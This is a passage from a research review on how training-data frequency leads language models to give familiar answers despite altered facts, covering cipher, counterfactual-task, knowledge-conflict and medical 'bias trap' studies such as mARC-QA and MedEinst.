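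The exception was the birthday task, in which GPT-4 gave the right date for 99 per cent of the public figures whose names appear most often online and for 23 per cent of the least mentioned. A model can use a general procedure to reverse words that are rare in its training data, but it has to learn each person's birthday separately. McCoy and colleagues had predicted that an input's rarity would affect accuracy only when the model needs stored information about that input.

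Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because shifting a letter by thirteen places twice returns the original letter. The cipher therefore allows a direct comparison of the effects of input and output probability. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21 per cent. Decoding turns gibberish into English and encoding does the reverse, so GPT-4 evidently coped better with improbable input than with improbable output.

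On this evidence, a model with a general method for working out the answer should not fail on an altered case just because the case is unusual. A question that mentions a glass eye is unusual, but so is every message in rot-13. However, these tests compared common inputs with rare ones, and none used a rare input that closely resembles a common one with a different answer.

A model might also recall answers to familiar clinical cases, as it does with birthdays, without working them out. It would then have no stored answer for the altered case, and the nearest one would be the textbook answer. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that sensitivity to input probability is a sign of such recall. The weak effect of input probability on GPT-4's rot-13 encoding suggests to them that it had memorised the encoded forms of some individual words.

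A small later experiment supports the conjecture. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to encode 25 texts of English words and 25 of invented words, such as "rakibo", with a Caesar cipher. At a shift of 3, it encoded 64 per cent of the English texts correctly and 4 per cent of the invented ones. The correct output is gibberish in both conditions, so the difference must lie in the input. At shifts of 6 and 9, it encoded almost no texts of either kind correctly. These results would be expected if GPT-4o had stored the encoded forms of common words for the well-known shift of 3 and had no reliable method for other shifts.

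The results for decoding were different, because GPT-4o then wrote out the letter substitutions before answering. It correctly decoded 100, 80 and 68 per cent of the English texts at shifts of 3, 6 and 9. For invented words it decoded 28, 40 and 32 per cent, so the famous shift of 3 had no advantage. Part of the gap between English and invented words may come from the way models split text into tokens, since invented words break into unfamiliar pieces. GPT-4o's errors did not come from getting the rule wrong. In another condition, Musawi and Lu asked for a table of the substitutions together with the final text. The tables were correct, but at a shift of 9 the final text was right only 2 per cent of the time, even with English words.

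### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A professional who meets an altered case has to notice the change and then apply it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) separated these two steps using eleven pairs of tasks, each made up of a usual version and a version with one rule changed. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. In one pair, the models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in base 9. In another, they worked out what a Python program would return, first with list items numbered from 0, as in standard Python, and then in an imaginary dialect that numbers them from 1.

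Each pair came with a comprehension check, an easier question that a model can answer only if it has registered the new rule. For base 9, the check asked which number comes next after a given one. These are GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual version | Changed version | Check on the changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 10 or base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
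| Running Python code, counting from 0 or 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Logic with ordinary or false premises | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Legality of chess openings, with knights and bishops in their usual places or swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| The card game SET, with its usual rules or one rule inverted | 100% | 61% | 96% |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so 54 per cent accuracy is close to guessing. In the check, however, GPT-4 correctly identified where the knights and bishops stood. A model can evidently register a changed rule without applying it. In altered professional cases, a model may likewise restate the changed fact correctly and still answer as if it were absent.

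The results for different number bases are the best evidence that frequency contributed. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but bases 8 and 16 are far more common because programmers use them. Answering without intermediate steps, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent in base 8 and 63 per cent in base 16, against 23 per cent in base 9 and 38 per cent in base 11. Wu and colleagues used general knowledge to judge how common each variant is, whereas McCoy and colleagues counted occurrences in text collections. McCoy and colleagues regard the drop in accuracy under changed rules as a special case of models being sensitive to how common a task is.

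As with the linear function, lower accuracy alone does not show whether the models gave the answer that the usual rule would require. Two of Wu and colleagues' tasks offer some evidence that they did. One asked for code that draws an object flipped or rotated, along with a straight line to check that the model understood the instruction. GPT-4 sometimes transformed the line correctly but left the object, such as a house or penguin, unchanged. The other, a logic task, asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises, regardless of whether it was true in the real world. All four models did better when the correct answer matched their own judgment of whether the conclusion was true, which suggests that they were partly judging its truth and disregarding the premises.

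Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not make both versions of every task equally hard. Base 11 requires an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer than in base 10. The measured gap in accuracy between the two versions could also be too small, because the training text probably contains some examples of the changed versions. The gap narrowed when the prompt included sixteen worked examples, which raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39 to 88 per cent. Models that did well on the usual version also tended to do well on the changed one, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in the same model.

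### From ciphers to professional questions

These experiments show that probability can lead a model away from the correct answer even when the question fully determines it. The effect appeared in models that people used, on tasks where the wrong answer could not be defended as a reasonable judgement. When McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 work through ciphers step by step instead of answering at once, its accuracy rose but still varied with the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer. The same effects later appeared in o1, though they were weaker.

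The results on output probability are the least relevant to professional questions, because the correct answer can be a stock phrase and a multiple-choice exam lists every option. The "chanted" experiment is more relevant to the link between a case and its usual answer, as are the few errors in Pig Latin, drawing and logic where a model clearly used the standard version instead. There is therefore much less relevant evidence than the eleven tasks in each study suggest.

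In medicine, unlike in a cipher task, a preference for the common answer is usually justified, and it causes errors only when a stated fact rules out the common disease. Good scores on ordinary exam questions are therefore not evidence against the effect, and GPT-4's score of 13 per cent on unlikely messages does not predict its score on altered cases.

It is also unclear whether the effect should be stronger or weaker for professional questions. Their changed facts are in plain language, and models have been trained on far more sentences about glass eyes and missing limbs than text with shifted letters, so the facts should be harder to miss. But the nursing-home case requires a medical inference, which none of these puzzles tests, while decoding "punagrq" requires only a rule that the prompt supplies.

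McCoy and colleagues argue only that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for language models than common ones, not that they are impossible. For this reason they mostly used plain prompts, although they knew that better prompting would raise the scores. They report informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better. They suspect that humans are less sensitive to frequency, but they did not test people under the same conditions, and people also do better on tasks they have practised.

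This kind of claim is hard to refute. If a model answers all the common and rare questions correctly, McCoy and colleagues can reply that a harder test would show the difference, and they say explicitly that finding it in one setting is enough to support their claim. That is a fair standard for a theory about how training shapes models. But a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it will give the textbook answer when a patient's notes rule that answer out, which cannot be estimated from a comparison between two ciphers.

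## Training-data counts and conflicts between stored and supplied facts

McCoy and colleagues had to estimate the frequency of their ciphers and Pig Latin variants from text collections that stood in for the training data. Other researchers have used models whose training text is public, so they could count the relevant words or documents directly. A few have trained models on text in which they set the frequencies themselves. Most of this work examines how frequency affects probability. A smaller group of experiments uses prompts that contradict a fact the model has stored.

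### Counting numbers and documents

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often whole numbers occur in the Pile, the training text for three models with up to 6 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply a first number below 100 by a second number of at most 50, as in 23 × 18. They ranked the first numbers by frequency and compared accuracy on the most common tenth with that on the rarest tenth.

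With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest model, GPT-J-6B, answered 36 per cent of the multiplication problems correctly. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common numbers than on the rarest. Even the rarer numbers occur on the order of millions of times in the Pile, so the model had seen all of them often. The gap rose to 90 points when the researchers ranked problems by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer. That count is closer to how often a pairing occurs, which the frequency explanation mainly relies on.

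Frequency mattered less where the model had an easy general rule. Converting decades to years, for example, only requires adding a zero. The gap there was 39 points with two worked examples and disappeared with eight, when accuracy reached almost 100 per cent. In converting years to months, eight examples raised accuracy from 22 to 45 per cent, but the gap stayed above 50 points.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Small numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty. But difficulty cannot easily explain why accuracy was more than 20 points higher on products of 24 than on products of 23.

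Factual questions allow a more direct count of pairings. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to trivia questions, such as which city Dante was born in. For the Dante question, a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 to above 55 per cent as the number of relevant documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

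The count is rough, since 33 per cent of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained some that was relevant. But the pairing did matter, because among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with how often either name appeared on its own. A model can therefore train on a lot of text about Dante and still not learn where he was born.

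Rare questions might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered them. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The comparison is weakened, however, because people could read a Wikipedia page with the answer while the models had to rely on memory.

The researchers then changed the counts. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, one of the collections that McCoy and colleagues used. They drew 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, since the first model seldom answered those correctly either. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 per cent fewer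 steps, which made it slightly worse in general. This general decline could explain only part of a large drop concentrated on the common questions.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared the counts across five text collections. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact common in one collection was nearly always common in the others. At least for trivia, this supports using public text as a stand-in for a company's private training data.

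Newer work extends such counts from trivia to ordinary prose. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the probabilities that about 1,400 saved versions of models, from different points in training, gave to words in sentences absent from their training text. Three quantities explained up to 98 per cent of the variation: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words.

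Early in training, the models' probabilities mostly followed the frequency of single words. Later they followed the frequency of two-word sequences, then of sequences of three or more words, and their correlation with single-word frequency fell. This agrees with the argument that the pairing of a case and its answer matters more than how common the answer is in general. But the researchers counted sequences of at most five words, and a changed fact in a medical question may be several sentences away from the answer. Even an almost perfect match to these short sequences in ordinary prose would not show whether a model handles the changed fact correctly.

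In all these studies, higher frequency is associated with better performance, because the common answer is also the correct one. The frequency explanation of answer override predicts that higher frequency worsens performance when the common answer is wrong, and testing this requires a different kind of experiment.

### Setting the frequency during training

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions, some of them false. In one condition, all the false solutions to a given type of problem followed the same wrong rule. For example, the rule might expand *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*. The false solutions thus formed a coherent system, as consistent as the correct one. Krestnikov varied their share of the training text and then checked which of two solutions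 to the same problem the model found more probable per token:

| Share of false solutions in the training text | Problems on which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

The models' preference followed the majority, even when the majority solution was false. The right-hand column counts problems and does not measure the strength of each preference. A model that reproduced the proportions exactly would give the false solution a probability of 60 per cent on every problem in the second row, so it would prefer that solution every time. The gradual rise suggests that the models' estimates varied from problem to problem, so that a narrow majority determined the preference in most cases but not all.

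These models had only 3.5 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a small chatbot. At equal shares, however, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters behaved similarly, giving the correct solution 49 to 51 per cent of the probability they divided between the two.

Frequency had less influence when the errors were inconsistent. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59 per cent of the probability when random errors were equally frequent, and 36 per cent when they were four times as frequent. Frequency alone would give it 50 and 20 per cent. The correct solution had no such advantage over most errors that followed a coherent rule. The exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation. Against that rule, the correct solution received 56 per cent in a model of the same size.

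Krestnikov had expected models to favour whichever system they could encode more compactly, hence the title. Two experiments designed to confirm this did not, and the revised paper no longer presents compression as a measured mechanism, only as a motivation for the work. A further experiment suggests that predictability may matter. When the false answer depended on a visible digit in a way the model could learn, the correct answer's share fell from 55 to 43 per cent in a 474-million-parameter model. That share was measured against all the false answers the generator could produce, and the correct answer still scored higher than the specific false answer used in the training text. Lower confidence in the arithmetic could also explain the fall.

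Textbook cases resemble the coherent condition because many texts draw the same conclusion from warfarin and drowsiness. However, Krestnikov's problems don't indicate whether a correct or a false solution will follow, so the model can use only the proportions of each in its training text. In an altered case, the changed fact provides such an indication. In terms of Bayes' rule, the experiment shows how training text sets the prior, but not whether clear evidence would overcome it.

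The number of repetitions is also an incomplete measure of what a model learns. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

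After repeated statements of a fact, the models could often state it but not use it. One question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grader accepted any answer that expressed the fact, and a strict one required the right conclusion. The lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than the strict ones after repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. More repetition did not help the models apply the fact consistently.

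A count of textbook cases could therefore overstate or understate how much a model has learned from them. A thousand copies of one exam question might teach a model less than fifty differently worded case reports. If the training data repeats an exception many times in the same words, the model may be able to recite it without applying it to a patient.

### Stored and supplied capitals

Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts about the capital of Poland resemble those in an earlier study, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). After the false statement that the capital is London, the model could give the stored answer, "Warsaw", or the supplied one, "London". Pairing each country with the capitals of all the others produced 62,992 prompts.

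The main models were from the Pythia family, which were trained on the Pile. Yu and colleagues searched its 210 million documents for mentions of each country, each city, and both together. They sorted the prompts into ten groups by frequency. The models gave the stored capital more often when the country was more common in the training text. The frequency explanation predicts this, because models should learn common facts more firmly.

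Models were less likely to answer with the supplied city when it was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. A general bias toward frequent words would have the opposite effect. One possible reason is that Beijing appears so often with China in the training text that models are unlikely to pair it with another country. That would again suggest that pairings of words matter more than the frequency of single words, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

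Among the models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones gave the stored answer more often. The change appeared first for the countries mentioned most often in the training data and spread to rarer ones as model size increased. Better knowledge of facts thus made the models less likely to use a conflicting fact supplied in the prompt. This trend may not continue in today's much larger models, and Fouilhé and colleagues did not find the relation with frequency in every model they tested.

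Answering "Warsaw" is also not clearly a mistake, because the prompt does not say whether to accept the false statement or correct it. Yu and colleagues describe the task as ambiguous. An altered professional case is different because a statement like "the patient has a glass eye" contradicts no fact about the world, so there is no reason to doubt it unless it looks like a slip.

### Attention heads that favour each answer

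Yu and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network that produced the two answers. Their models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates that list in a series of layers. An *attention head*, a component of a layer, weights the earlier tokens and adds information from them to the current token's list. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

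Because each head adds its own contribution, researchers can estimate how much it alone raises the logit of "Warsaw" relative to that of "London". Yu and colleagues did this for all 384 heads of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, using 100 prompts on which the model gave the stored answer and 100 on which it gave the supplied one. Some heads, which they called memory heads, consistently raised the logit of the stored city relative to that of the city in the prompt. Others, which they called in-context heads, had the opposite effect.

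To check that a head influenced the answer, the researchers changed its contribution while the model was running. Multiplying one memory head's contribution by −0.7, which reversed its effect, raised the share of supplied answers across all prompts from 26 to 86 per cent and cut the share of stored answers from 43 to 4 per cent. It also removed the relation with frequency, so that the model gave the false capital from the prompt about as often for common countries as for rare ones. Strengthening an in-context head had a weaker effect and left the relation with frequency in place.

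This is good evidence that the frequency effect in this task acted through the recall of stored facts, but not that the model has a general switch between memory and prompt. When the researchers used the same settings on facts from other fields, such as which company developed a product, both stored and supplied answers became less common and the model produced more invalid ones. The memory head mostly promoted geographical words, so reversing it may have weakened the model's access to capitals in particular and had little effect on how the model treats evidence. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a similarly specialised head, which moves the name of a country to the final position and can itself turn it into the name of the capital.

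Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied the same kind of conflict with a wider range of facts. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the stored answer is "Apple" and the supplied answer is "Google". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, gave the supplied answer the higher probability in 96 per cent of 10,000 prompts.

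Inside the model, the most active attention heads all attended to the position of the supplied answer, "Google", including the heads that favoured the stored answer, "Apple". The heads favouring "Apple" worked mainly by lowering the logit of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". Increasing a few attention weights at the position of "Google" made the stored fact considerably stronger. A model can therefore give the familiar answer by suppressing new information that it has already processed. If models handle altered questions in the same way, which nobody has established, a textbook answer would not show that the model had missed the changed fact.

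The figure of 96 per cent overstates how often the false statement displaced an answer the model would otherwise have given. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found an error in the selection of prompts. The 10,000 prompts were supposed to contain only facts that GPT-2 small completed correctly without the false statement, but the model ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of them.

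After correcting the selection, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, more attention heads shared the work and far fewer of them were specialised. When the researchers replaced the repeated sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone?", the logit of the supplied answer fell markedly. Much of that answer's earlier success evidently came from copying the end of a sentence that had just appeared in the prompt.

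The conflict experiments are a limited guide to altered cases because, in the capital and iPhone tasks, the prompt contains the supplied answer word for word and a model can produce it by copying. The altered detail "He has no brain" does not contain the answer "obtain more history", so the model has to work out that the usual danger cannot arise, and then which option remains sensible. An attention head that copies words cannot do this on its own, so altered cases may be harder than these conflicts even when the stored association is equally strong.

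Newer models do well when a task only requires them to adopt a stated fact. O'Neill and colleagues included in an untrained model's prompts invented facts, most of which contradicted ordinary knowledge. The model scored 91 per cent under lenient grading, against 4 per cent without the facts. However, the lenient grader accepted answers that merely expressed the facts, so the score is weak evidence that the model drew the right conclusions from them.

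### How far a context moves an answer

Counting stored and supplied answers ignores changes too small to alter the model's first choice. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a measure that includes them. Their *susceptibility score* describes how strongly a model's answers to a question *q* depend on the context that comes before it:

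susceptibility(*q*) = Σ over contexts *c* of P(*c*) × [Σ over answers *a* of P(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log (P(*a* | *c*, *q*) / P(*a* | *q*))]

Here P(*c*) is the weight given to each context, and P(*a* | *q*) is the probability of the answer averaged over all contexts. The part in square brackets is the *persuasion score* of a single context, which measures how far that context moves the answers from the average. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score, which is the mutual information between context and answer.

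A model might be given one of two equally likely contexts, one stating that the capital of Poland is Warsaw and the other that it is London. If the model always gives the capital stated in the context, its susceptibility is 1 bit. If it answers "London" 20 per cent of the time after the false statement and never after the true one, its susceptibility is 0.11 bits. If the context does not affect its answers, its susceptibility is zero.

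Du and colleagues expected models to rely more on stored knowledge for people and places that are common in the training text, so questions about them would score lower. They report that scores do vary with the model's likely familiarity with the subject. This fits the trend for countries in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The measure can be used for any question with comparable contexts.

For an altered case, the two contexts could describe the same patient with and without the changed fact. A score near zero would mean that the fact had no effect on the answer. A higher score would not rule out override, though, because the textbook answer can lose probability and still be the more likely one, as in the glass-eye example. The score also doesn't measure whether a change is justified, since a model that accepted every false statement would score very high.

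### Diseases in text and in the population

A model's preference for a diagnosis that is common in text is reasonable only if that diagnosis is also common among patients. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tested a related question, whether the demographic groups associated with a disease in text match the groups it affects. They counted how often 89 diseases were mentioned in the Pile near words for gender, race or ethnicity. They also measured the probability that several models assigned to sentences stating that patients with a given disease are usually members of a given group. For 15 of the diseases, they could compare the results with US health statistics.

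Mentions in the Pile poorly reflected real disease rates across groups. White people were the racial or ethnic group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases. Indigenous people were among the groups mentioned least, although they often had the highest rates in the health statistics. The researchers also compared the real rates with the rankings from models trained only on the Pile. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was near zero regardless of model size.

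The models' rankings agreed somewhat better with the counts in the Pile, especially for gender, but still matched them poorly. For race and ethnicity, the group that a model ranked first for a disease was generally not the one that appeared most often with it in the Pile. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all diseases, while the counts put Indigenous people second from last for 86 of 89. The match did not improve for diseases that the Pile mentions more often. For gender, larger models generally followed the counts less closely than smaller ones.

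The weak match could mean that frequency has a limited effect on these judgements, or that Chen and colleagues counted the wrong thing. They looked for words within 250 tokens of each other and could not check what the words meant in context, so "white blood cells" could count as a mention of white people. A text can also mention a disease and a group together without saying that the disease is common in that group. Kandpal and colleagues had better reason to expect that a document about Dante and Florence would state the relevant fact.

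Chen and colleagues tested several versions of Llama 2, including some adjusted to human preferences and some with additional medical training. None of these methods corrected the original model's errors about who gets which disease. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and all had to judge a sentence without reasoning about it first.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, found a similar mismatch in the language doctors use. They took 100 abbreviations from hospital discharge notes and estimated how many documents in three public training collections used each one in its medical sense. "AVSS", meaning a patient has no fever and stable vital signs, appeared 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 documents of Dolma, the largest collection. "GBM", for the brain tumour glioblastoma, appeared 1,824 times in the notes but in about 204,000 Dolma documents.

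Models interpreted an abbreviation correctly more often when it was common in the training collections. A model may therefore handle the terms in published writing about a rare tumour well but a routine remark in a patient's notes badly. This matters for altered cases because the decisive fact could be in shorthand. A model that misread it would give the textbook answer because it did not know the abbreviation, even if it had no particular bias towards the textbook case.

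### Counts of textbook cases

None of these studies counted how often textbook cases appear in training data and linked those counts to answer override. Jia and colleagues measured the frequency of medical terms, and Chen and colleagues measured how often diseases appear near words for groups of people. Yu and colleagues did relate counts to whether models used stored or supplied information, but only for capital cities. These studies leave open whether models fail more often on altered versions of the more common professional cases.

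Researchers could get a first count with the method that Jia and colleagues used for abbreviations. They searched for documents containing an abbreviation, sampled up to 500, and had GPT-4o judge whether each used it in the intended sense. A similar search could find reports of drowsy patients on warfarin, but a reader or a model would need to separate reports of a bleed from those in which a scan ruled it out. Otherwise, the count of textbook cases would include the exceptions.

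Even an accurate count would leave the cause uncertain, because common cases differ from rare ones in ways besides frequency. Deleting documents from the training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did, is less suitable here because removing every text about warfarin and brain bleeds would also remove much of what a model needs to recognise when a bleed is impossible.

Adding invented cases to the training data would avoid this problem. Researchers could make up several diseases, each with a standard treatment and a condition that makes the treatment useless. The training text would explain every condition equally often, but would contain 10 ordinary case reports for one disease and 1,000 for another, in varied wording. Researchers would then ask the model to treat patients who have the condition. If it prescribed the useless treatment more often for the disease with 1,000 reports, that would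 suggest frequency was the cause, because the diseases would otherwise be alike.

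## Altered questions in medicine, law and economics

To test the frequency explanation on professional questions, researchers need the unaltered originals and a comparison between common and rare cases. Recent work in medicine and criminal law pairs thousands of altered questions with their originals, but does not sort the pairs by how often each case appears in training text.

### Familiar cues in medical exam questions

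Kim and colleagues designed mARC-QA around the *Einstellung* effect, in which habits of thought formed by past experience keep people from seeing a better solution. Some questions pair a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual answer, as with the man without a brain. Others make a quick diagnosis or treatment tempting but omit something the doctor needs, such as part of the history or a simple examination, so the right answer is to obtain it. A third type gives a laboratory value at or just past a familiar cut-off and describes circumstances in which that cut-off does not apply.

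Questions that omit information differ slightly from altered questions. A model that recommends treating a patient too early, for example, may have failed to notice that information is missing rather than overlooked a stated fact.

In 53 per cent of the questions, one option is to seek more information. If that option were right every time it appeared, a test-taker who always chose it would score at least 53 per cent, higher than any model's score. A model could therefore lose many points because of task frequency alone, since seeking more information is rarely the correct answer in exams.

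The five physicians averaged 66 per cent. The best models, in versions from around the end of 2024, were DeepSeek-R1 at 52 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at 50 per cent, and o1 at 48 per cent. The physicians' lead over each model was statistically significant, though three of the five were internists and many of the questions came from other specialties.

These scores do not separate answer override from other mistakes, because mARC-QA has no unaltered versions of its questions. For example, the smaller medical models, MedAlpaca and two versions of Meditron, scored close to zero, well below the roughly 20 per cent expected from guessing, because their answers went off topic.

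Kim and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36 per cent on these and 73 per cent on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 per cent on the same 20, almost exactly its score on the whole test. If the same familiar clinical pictures had misled both the physicians and the model, the model should also have done worse on these questions. The sample is small and the uncertainty in the model's score is large (32 to 70 per cent), but the result suggests that the model and the physicians found different questions hard. On nine of the 20, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 runs, and its explanations followed the constraints that most physicians had missed. The model can evidently base its answer on a stated fact at least some of the time.

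The prompts may have made the models more likely to give the familiar answer, which is the error the test was meant to expose. Each prompt began with worked examples from MMLU, a collection of ordinary exam questions where the familiar answer is usually right. Running the test without examples, or with examples in which the correct step is to wait, would show how much of the error came from the prompt and how much from training.

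### One finding changed, and the diagnosis with it

Unlike mARC-QA, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the original version of every altered case. It contains 5,383 pairs covering 49 diseases. The cases come from DDXPlus, a dataset for automatic diagnosis, and include only patients for whom the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor differed in probability by less than 0.5 per cent.

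A language model turned each patient's recorded symptoms and past illnesses into a first-person account. It then found the phrase most typical of the original diagnosis and not typical of the competing diagnosis. It replaced that finding with one of similar weight from the competing diagnosis's list, changing only one sentence. Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the results, and a pair entered the test if at least two accepted the new diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96 per cent.

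One pair of questions describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Members of his family have had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the original version, he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

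The study's main measure, the *bias trap rate*, is the share of correctly diagnosed originals for which the model gives the same diagnosis to the altered version:

bias trap rate = pairs with the original diagnosis given to both versions / pairs with the original version diagnosed correctly

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3 per cent of the original cases correctly and had a bias trap rate of 51.9 per cent. It therefore kept the old diagnosis in 0.543 × 0.519, or 28.2 per cent, of all pairs. It was right on both versions in 15.8 per cent. The remaining 10.3 per cent are pairs in which it solved the original and then moved to some third diagnosis. The same calculation for four models gives these shares of all pairs:

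| Model | Original correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Both correct | Moved to a third diagnosis | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 28.2% | 15.8% | 10.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 32.6% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 18.1% | 12.4% | 11.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 19.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 46.1% |

A model can have a lower bias trap rate without making better use of the changed finding. Of the originals that each model had solved, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solved the altered version in 29 per cent, although Claude's bias trap rate was nine points lower. Claude's wrong answers gave a third diagnosis more often than GPT-5's did.

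The rates are high for all these models, and keeping the same answer after a decisive change suggests answer override, but it is less certain that the change was decisive. A past clot makes a pulmonary embolism more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker whose relatives have had one, and a doctor would want a scan before choosing. The three judges were prompted to assess whether the account made the new diagnosis plausible and likely, but not whether the old one had become wrong. Unlike a diagnosis of a brain bleed in a man without a brain, some of the answers counted as errors here may therefore be defensible.

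The way Chen and colleagues selected patients partly answers this objection. In DDXPlus, the two diagnoses were almost equally probable before the change, so replacing a finding that favours one with a finding that favours the other should make the second more likely. But this answer depends on the dataset's probabilities, and a doctor might well think that a man who has already had a collapsed lung is much more likely to have another than to have a clot. The altered version also keeps the family history that supports a collapsed lung.

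Choosing near-ties also affects which pairs are counted. Suppose a model tends to diagnose a collapsed lung whenever a young man has sudden chest pain. It gets the original version right and the altered version wrong, so the pair counts towards the bias trap rate. A model that tends to diagnose pulmonary embolism gets the original wrong, so the rate excludes the pair. Adding the pairs in which a model gave the competing diagnosis to both versions would show how much of the rate comes from a general tendency to give similar texts the same answer.

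### What the models did with the new finding

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the errors of three reasoning models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, by how their written reasoning handled the new finding. Human experts checked a sample of the results. In "blindness", the finding never appears in the reasoning. In "underthinking", the finding appears, but the model keeps the most likely diagnosis without testing it. In "overthinking", the model invents a mechanism that makes the finding fit the old diagnosis.

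For GPT-5's errors, the shares were just over 35 per cent blindness, 43 per cent underthinking and 22 per cent overthinking. The paper gives the last two as shares of the errors in which the model mentioned the decisive finding, but since all three add up to about 100 per cent, they are probably shares of all its errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the finding in nearly two thirds of the cases it got wrong, and simply overlooking it cannot explain those errors.

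The categories do not identify a cause, because all three could result from a strong association between the symptoms and the old diagnosis, or from weak medical inference if the model does not know how much a past clot should count. The model may also have processed a finding that it does not mention, since Ortu and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 that suppressed an answer they were attending to.

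To reduce the errors, Chen and colleagues built ECR-Agent, a system that makes a model check evidence before making a diagnosis. The model, Qwen3-32B, proposes five diagnoses and separately lists the patient's findings as present, absent or not mentioned. The system then searches medical databases for findings that distinguish the five diagnoses, marks which findings support or contradict each diagnosis, and penalises any diagnosis whose expected findings are missing. A final step weighs the evidence and compares the patient with stored cases.

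These checks lowered Qwen3-32B's bias trap rate from 43.5 to 38.3 per cent. Adding experience from 853 training cases, on which GPT-5 had corrected the system's mistakes, lowered it further to 33.8 per cent. The share of pairs with both versions correct rose from 11.9 to 24.2 per cent. But the full system also solved 69.5 per cent of the original cases, up from 40.3, so the share of all pairs in which it kept the old diagnosis rose from 17.5 to 23.5 per cent.

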